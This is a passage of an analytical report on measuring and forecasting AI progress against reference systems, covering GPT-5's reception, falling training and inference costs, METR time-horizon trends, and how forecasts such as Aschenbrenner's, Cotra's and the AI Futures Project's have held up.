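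In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi called GPT-5 a "pretty big advance over GPT-4" that had "happened in stages", and blamed much of the disappointment on the name. Understanding AI similarly judged GPT-5 at least as good as anything else on the market, but not the breakthrough people expected from something called GPT-5. Some people had been waiting for a model of that name since November 2023.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this debate by giving the same models different names, without changing their dates. Lovely suggests that it could have called o3 "GPT-5" when it demonstrated the model in December 2024. On Epoch's index, o3 is about 21 points above GPT-4, so the new number would have marked a large jump. The model of August 2025 might then have been GPT-5.1, and few people would have complained that it was only 3 points better than o3.

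Forecasters who relied on trends instead of model names were less surprised by GPT-5. Before the release, Wildeford predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which was below his forecast, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". She and Wildeford were presumably using different trend lines, since the horizon had grown faster in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period since 2019.

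A result that fits the trend can still disappoint people who expected faster progress. After the o3 demonstration, some people thought reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for correct answers, might suddenly accelerate progress in 2025. Wildeford considers GPT-5 strong evidence against that, and thezvi also thought it made the fastest scenarios less likely. Both views are compatible with steady progress, but much of the press, and soon people in Washington, took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling.

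### The verdict after the models of 2026

Progress did not slow after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162.5 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 173.4 in November, about 23 points above GPT-5. That gain took 15 months, whereas the similar gain of about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29. Epoch's straight-line trend, extended to mid-November, gives about 168, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is above the line but within that interval, so it is consistent with steady progress and doesn't show a further acceleration.

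Newport had asked whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while, and the answer was no. He was more accurate about pretraining. Epoch finds that the best models without extended reasoning improved by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so making models bigger does seem to have become a slow way to improve them. But he wrongly expected little from the method that replaced it.

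Interconnects was closer, but its forecast of slightly slower benchmark progress over the following 6 to 18 months also looks wrong so far. Lovely had guessed that the remaining progress would be less transformative, but eight months later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the harm it could do to other people's software.

The critics' best remaining argument is that benchmarks miss some of what makes a model useful. Marcus told Newport that he rarely heard companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, despite the higher scores. Wildeford points out that benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, and that reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks, so scores may rise faster than ability at writing or open-ended research. The models of 2026 have the same problem. When METR asked some of them to design new tests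 for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

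## Measuring progress by the falling cost of matching an old system

Critics and defenders of GPT-5 argued about how far it was ahead of older models. Researchers can also take an old system's level of performance and measure how quickly it becomes cheaper or easier to reach. They express the result in dollars, arithmetic operations or months, which avoids the problem that ability has no natural unit.

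This comparison has three versions. *Training cost* is what a developer spends, in money or computation, to make a new model that performs as well as the old one. *Price of use* is what a customer pays for answers as good as the old system's. *Delay* is the time until other developers match the old system, especially with a model that anyone can download. In each version, someone has to define a match by choosing a test and a pass mark.

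### Training cost: AlexNet and GPT-2

AlexNet, a 2012 program that labelled photographs, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later networks needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network matched AlexNet if its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images.

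By 2019 the most efficient network could match AlexNet with 44 times fewer training operations. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The number of operations needed had halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper over the same period, so the two gains together would have cut the cost of training by a factor of about 480.

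The result depends heavily on the chosen accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the images and spent almost a third of its training on the last 0.3 points. With 78.8% as the target, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They also changed how quickly the newer networks' training steps shrank. This hardly affected the networks' final accuracy, but it often made them two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level. People rarely tune a new network to reach an old target quickly, so a careless comparison could easily miss this improvement.

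Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, made a similar measurement for GPT-2. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost of OpenAI's original training run in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 Google chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he trained a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

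Most of the saving came from using less chip time. Karpathy's run took about 24 chip-hours and OpenAI's took 5,376, which is 221 times as many. The price of a chip-hour fell only from $8 to about $3. But Karpathy's chips were much faster than OpenAI's, so these figures don't show how much of the saving came from better training methods.

Karpathy judges whether a model matches GPT-2 by its score on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and his model scored 0.2585. Using 22 benchmarks is safer than using one, but GPT-2 became famous for writing coherent paragraphs, which benchmarks of this kind measure only indirectly. Nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project, requires contributors' improvements to work for models of several sizes, which offers some protection against tuning a model just to beat GPT-2's score. By early March contributors had cut the time needed to match GPT-2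 to about two hours, most recently by switching to a different training dataset.

### How fast training methods improve

*Algorithmic efficiency* covers savings from better methods and data, as opposed to faster or cheaper chips. Ho and colleagues estimated it for language models without training any. They used the capability scale that led to Epoch's index, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

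capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

In this formula, *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families made by Meta, since the models in a family share a training method. The average value of *k* was 0.168. They then found *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

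With *k* at 0.168, doubling the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.116 units of capability. A year of better methods adds 0.297 units, as much as 2.55 doublings would. Since 2<sup>2.55</sup> is about 5.9, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of roughly 6 each year.

The range around this estimate runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The LLaMA 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20 times. A lower *k* means extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

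*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly running models, rather than training them, became more efficient. It used the prices of open-weight models, because any company can offer these and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for better methods. This estimate covers only models that offered the best value when they were released. When all open-weight models are included, the gain disappears on one of the two benchmarks.

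| Source | Period | What fell | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Operations to train a match for AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Karpathy | 2019–2026 | Dollars to train a match for GPT-2 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Operations to train a model of given capability | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Operations to run a model at a given score | 3 |

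Karpathy's figure includes the benefit of better chips, so it should be higher than an estimate for methods alone, but it is well below Ho and colleagues' central estimate. If the compute needed to match GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 6 every year, his run would have cost about 15 cents. Better methods may save more compute on large models than on small ones like GPT-2. Ho and colleagues mention this possibility, but their formula assumes the same saving at every size. Methods may also have improved faster in recent years than just after 2019. Ho and colleagues' estimate ranges from 1 to 50, so the two results don't really conflict.

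Training a model to a fixed level of performance has become cheaper, but this hasn't reduced developers' spending. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch research showing that the cost of training leading language models has risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than efficiency gains, and a comparison at a fixed level of performance doesn't measure new capabilities.

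### The price of use at a fixed level

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so many estimates use the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford University's AI Index 2025, which put the price of matching GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell over 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. Matching GPT-3.5 meant reaching the same score on a general-knowledge benchmark. Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* points out that this isn't the price of completing a customer's real request.

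*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a 2025 Epoch study found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate, that the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. It measures the cost of answering a question, so it accounts for how many tokens a model uses. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who wrote the report, chose five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. An OpenAI model from January 2025 could answer 81.25% of the questions correctly at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

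Epoch compared this decline with those in other technologies. DNA sequencing, a standard example of a rapidly falling price, became cheaper by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025. But the AI figures start only in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch extrapolated the earlier part of its chart.

The price falls fastest when an ability is new. Epoch estimates that it drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate would make the same performance 75 times cheaper, and the second 5 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. This pattern probably explains much of the spread between published estimates, since those based on newer abilities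 will show a faster fall.

Hindustan Times repeats one possible explanation from the report, that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until its rivals catch up. If so, part of the fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation. Epoch didn't test this explanation.

### Price per token and price per task

A customer pays for all the tokens a model uses on a task, so a lower price per token doesn't save money if the task takes many more of them. Reasoning models can produce thousands of tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of tokens that become 10 times cheaper while a slightly better result takes 100 times as many, so the better result costs 10 times as much as the old one.

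Based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12 on a set of competition mathematics problems. It also fell by a factor of about 5 on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. Over the same period, though, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year.

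Higher spending also explains some of the rise in benchmark scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast, though the effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more optimistic case using time horizons. It counted a task only if the model completed it for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, and tried fractions from a quarter down to 1/32. It argues that such limits don't slow the trend much.

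The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that having models reason at length will be a lasting expense, because a developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning each time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly, so the burden may not last. Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because users who always want the newest ability will keep paying a high price even if older abilities become cheaper for those willing to wait.

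A single price per token is also misleading because providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. In one set of programming runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the model's output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. Nearly all the other tokens were text that the model had already processed, for which providers charge much less. On 84 tasks in *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for controlling robots, OpenAI's Astra used 941 million tokens at an estimated cost of $9,913, while Claude Opus 5.5 used 1.63 billion tokens but cost $2,916.

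Zhu estimates a much slower fall in price than the others do. He finds that the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, prices take over a year to halve, compared with about three months at the rate Epoch estimates. Zhu averages over all the models on sale for which he has prices and benchmark scores, whereas Emberson and Roodman assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few real customers do.

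Existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year in Zhu's data. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. Anyone tracking the price of one model would therefore miss most of the change.

In August, Zhu also reported a result for the price per task, but he withdrew it in November. His token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he had applied to all the earlier months. His revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. They also can't be used to test Epoch's figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in Epoch's data. For now, the evidence that tasks are getting cheaper comes from Epoch and from Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates are fairly close to each other.

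### How long others take to catch up

The simplest way to measure delay is to count the months from a system's release until an open-weight model matches its score. Gundlach and colleagues cite two Epoch studies from 2024. One estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and the other estimated a few months to a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

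In November 2025, open-weight models were the cheapest option for most low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held most of the top scores.

Researchers can also express a gap in ability as a time lag. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind. At the 2023 rate of about 8 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of more than ten months. A shorter lag can mean that the leaders are improving faster, even if their rivals are no closer in ability.

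The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Counting from o3's demonstration instead of its release, for example, adds four months to every rival's delay. A model that its developer withholds, such as Claude Mythos Preview, may have no public release to count from.

A delay measured on general ability can also be wrong for a particular skill. For example, Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in cybersecurity than in general ability. If a skill is dangerous, the delay for that skill is the one that matters, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

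### Whether an equal score is a match

The main objection to all these measurements is that two models with the same test score may not be equally capable. A small model could match GPT-3.5 on general-knowledge questions but write worse letters or follow long instructions less reliably, in which case its low price would be for a worse product.

Choosing the cheapest model that passes makes this more likely. Suppose ten cheap models are all slightly worse than the old system, but their test scores are a few points too high or too low. One of them may pass because its score is too high, and its price would then go into the estimate. Requiring a match on several tests reduces the problem, since a model is unlikely to score too high on all of them by chance.

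Developers can also train a model specifically to do well on well-known tests. The resulting score can still be meaningful, because a model that has practised thousands of mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics. But if the model has memorised the answers, or learned tricks that work only on that test, it will be much less useful to customers than its score suggests. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the risk, and according to Hindustan Times, this kind of training can't explain the whole fall in price. That seems right for a factor of 13 a year, but the training could still account for a good part of it.

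Zhu could check nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale, and six of them showed signs consistent with contamination. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated fall in price shrank from 40% to 29% a year with his main method, and from 59% to 32% with another. The price estimate depends on how far apart the models are, which a ranking doesn't show.

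*Distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, raises a different problem. The new model may really match the old system on the tasks that matter, but its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. If the stronger model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and the distilled one took 10<sup>23</sup>, the distilled model looks 100 times more efficient, although its developer could not have made it without the stronger one.

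Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, while Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as a form of algorithmic progress. Both choices suit what they measure. A customer benefits from a cheap distilled model however its developer made it, so distilled models belong in an estimate of the price of use. An estimate of the cost of building such a model from scratch has to either leave distilled models out or include the cost of training the stronger model. Distilled models also belong in estimates of delay, but a short delay then doesn't show that the developer could have reached the same level without a stronger model to distill.

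## Reference systems in forecasts

Forecasters also use earlier systems to predict how good future ones will be. Some take the improvement between two known models and assume it will happen again. Others put a known model's numbers into a larger calculation, or plot a series of models by date and extend the trend.

### From preschooler to high-schooler

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument that AI could repeat an earlier jump in ability. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler. GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4, four years later, outscored most high-school students on standard exams. Aschenbrenner argued that another improvement of that size by the end of 2027 could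 well produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

He measured the jump in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which combines extra training compute with better methods.

| Orders of magnitude from | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better methods | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Both | 4.5–6 | 3–6 |

His best guess for the second jump was five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He expected compute and methods each to add about half an order of magnitude per year, which comes to almost five between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027.

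He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The models of early 2024 answered without working through a problem first, had few tools and couldn't spend days on a project. He thought removing these limits would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published in *Lawfare* that August, disputed most of these premises, beginning with the school labels. It argued that GPT-4 could write a shopping list in verse but made things up, whereas a high-schooler can learn to drive and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. Aschenbrenner had himself called the comparison with people "difficult and flawed". GPT-4's poor result on the school exam in English literature supports the objection.

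The labels are the only link between the compute figures and the conclusion. School years aren't a unit of ability, and the calculation doesn't show how many of them correspond to an order of magnitude of compute. Someone could therefore accept every number in the table and still have no reason to expect an automated researcher.

Kannegieter also doubted that there would be enough good training text, which some analysts expected to run out around 2028, and pointed out that experts never write down much of what they know. Aschenbrenner had accepted that a data shortage could stall progress, but he guessed that developers would get around it, partly by having models practise on problems and learn from their failures, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

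Kannegieter's strongest claim was that language models can't reason. He cited GPT-4's failure at five-digit arithmetic and the ARC puzzles, on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. This objection is much weaker now. OpenAI released o1 six weeks later, and by Epoch AI's formula a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.2 should now solve over 99% of those puzzles. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would gain a great deal from thinking for longer was probably his best forecast.

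His forecast for training compute has been less accurate. He predicted growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which implies that a leading model released at the same time as GPT-5 would have used about 16 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 used 3 times as much. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-5, but in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that no leading company had since trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, although they were very unsure.

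METR's time horizons allow a rough check on the jump without relying on school labels. In the original estimates, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, a factor of 162. Another increase by the same factor would bring it to about 15 hours. With the revised figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the same calculation gives about 6 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in the spring. By this measure, the second jump is already complete, and it took about three years instead of four.

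Aschenbrenner was right that another very large improvement in AI was coming, but it hasn't yet produced the automated researcher he expected by the end of 2027. He had much less evidence that the improvement would be enough for that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and people remain central to the work.

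### GPT-3 and the human brain

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used GPT-3 differently in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. According to the AI Prophecy Index, a site that tracks forecasters, she was estimating when AI could make the economy grow ten times faster. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, and then when somebody could afford it, given cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets.

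No transformative AI system existed, so Cotra based her estimates of the computation needed to train one on biology and called them anchors. One anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations (10<sup>15</sup> a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or roughly 30 years). Another is the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave most of her probability to anchors between these, which are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain. Epoch AI notes that she gave 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

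Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a third of the lifetime anchor. If that anchor were right, a training run only three times larger than GPT-3's could have produced a system that transformed the economy, which was hard to believe of anything resembling GPT-3.

GPT-3 was also the obvious example of training with a short *horizon*, which in Cotra's model means how long a system has to act before it learns whether it did well. (METR later used the word for something else.) GPT-3 predicts one token, and the training software scores the prediction immediately. A system learning to run a business might have to wait months for a result. The horizon greatly affects the model's estimate of training computation, because the same number of examples takes 3,600 times as much computation if each covers an hour of activity instead of a second.

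In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2040. One of her changes was to treat "GPT-N", a scaled-up successor to GPT-3, as a separate anchor. Larger language models had kept improving with short-horizon training, so she thought it more likely that such training would be enough.

Not all the evidence from later systems supported earlier dates. By the estimates that Aschenbrenner used, GPT-4 took between 8 and 40 times as much training compute as the lifetime anchor, Cotra's lowest, yet economic growth did not speed up tenfold. That counts against the lifetime anchor. But Cotra had also assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed only every two to three years, which would cut it by a factor of about 4 in five years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for recent language models is a factor of 6 a year,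 or nearly 8,000 over five years. Their estimate is very uncertain, but even a factor of 2 a year would mean a 32-fold reduction over the same period.

The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. A biological anchor gives a forecaster a target that doesn't move each time a company releases a model. The forecast date still depends on how quickly developers approach the target, and Cotra could estimate that speed only from the AI systems of her time.

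### A line through dated models

METR extrapolates without a theory of the brain. It plots each leading model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A forecaster then extends the line to the task length that interests them.

The slope of a trend depends on its start date. In its January 2026 data, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

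GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only data points before 2023, and including them makes the long-term trend slower. Calculated from the first and last model in each period, the horizon's doubling time was about 222 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about 151 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The three early estimates are also the least reliable.

An error in the starting model's time horizon has little effect on a long trend, because the trend covers so many doublings. If GPT-2's true horizon were 4 seconds instead of 2, the average doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would rise from 187 days to 202, or about 8%. A short trend is much more sensitive. From GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. If GPT-4o's true horizon were 10 minutes, which is within METR's interval, the doubling time would be 112 days, or 20% longer.

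A trend line that starts in 2024 also leaves out March to November 2023, when GPT-4 hardly improved, according to METR's revised figures. Omitting that period makes growth look faster, but progress may really have sped up at the start of 2024, as Epoch AI's index suggests.

To project a date, a forecaster works out how many doublings remain and multiplies by the doubling time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes when it came out on 7 August 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings needed is

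log<sub>2</sub>(10,020 / 214) ≈ 5.5.

At 196 days each, these take about three years, ending in July 2028. At 89 days each, they take sixteen months, ending in December 2026. The table also shows the middle trend and the dates for a 40-hour week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-week tasks | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | June 2027 | July 2028 |
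| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | June 2026 | December 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can reportedly complete tasks about a week long. If so, the trend since 2024 predicted this about three months too early, the trend since 2023 two months too late, and the long trend nine months too late. One reported figure from a new set of tasks isn't enough to show which trend is best, but the long trend has clearly been too slow since GPT-5.

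Errors in the human working times affect the horizons more than the slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain times and for the attempts at which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two workers, would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. This would move a projected date by about eight months on the long trend and three and a half months on the short one. METR may also have given harder tasks to better workers, which could change the slope as well, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

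A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are easier to specify and score than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Naam argues that forecasts based on these tasks greatly overstate how long a research task AI can do. OpenAI's data support this claim. In October, its agents succeeded on slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own research. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tests was about a week.

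Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but the evidence for this is weaker. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the horizon doubled roughly twice in those seven months, which is close to METR's recent pace. The horizon on real work may therefore be far below the line but rising about as fast.

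### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough to show how new models affect them. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Since then the group has mostly forecast two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for a company's whole research staff, so it is harder to reach.

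| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (representative value from the group's model) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead), January 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

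The December 2025 model put superintelligence in July 2034. The Japanese commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) puts the delay at about four years and attributes it to physical limits that the older model left out, such as shortages of electricity and chips. Antena 3's Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, based on a Guardian article, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many others had also moved their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

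In February 2026 the group graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

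The grade for time horizons depended on which prediction the group used. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

By April the forecast dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, including METR's revised task set and results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

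Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolating how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates.

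The November revision followed a report about unreleased models. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's variant of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

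In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which put actual progress five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

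### Whether forecasters overreact

A new model's distance from the trend roughly indicates how far a forecast should move. If the model is one doubling ahead of the trend and the slope stays the same, every later forecast date becomes one doubling time earlier.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, as on the trend, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 7.2 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, about three-quarters of a doubling higher, which is enough to move later forecast dates three months earlier. When METR left out its public tasks, the estimate fell to 7.2 hours, matching the trend.

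Kokotajlo brought his median forward by about a year and a half by changing the slope and the target as well as the starting point. In a straight-line calculation with ten doublings to go, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the date 15 months earlier, and lowering the required horizon from three years to one moves it another six. METR's new data supported the change in slope. Changing the target because one model seemed impressive is harder to defend, since that model's score had already moved the starting point.

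Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, responded more cautiously to the release of GPT-5. He had thought models might reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. He compared it with the trend rather than with his hopes for the model, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps.

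The case that forecasters react too little comes from their record on benchmarks. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best models solved about 5% of it in 2021, and professional forecasters expected modest gains by the following June. The actual score was 50%, far above the top of their range. The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. But forecasters can also overestimate progress. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%.

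The newsletter writer thezvi thinks most of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's report, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

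If METR's estimate is right, the size of the November revision is reasonable. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which was then about 25 months away. At 1.9 times the speed, the same progress would take about 13 months, ending around the end of 2027. This calculation slightly overstates the shift, because his earlier forecast already allowed for some acceleration.

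It is harder to judge whether the estimate is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is also much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. On Epoch's public index, Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent with the steady trend since 2024. If the unreleased models are as good as METR's report implies, the index should start rising much faster than 14 points a year once they or similar models are released.

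## Reference systems in law and policy

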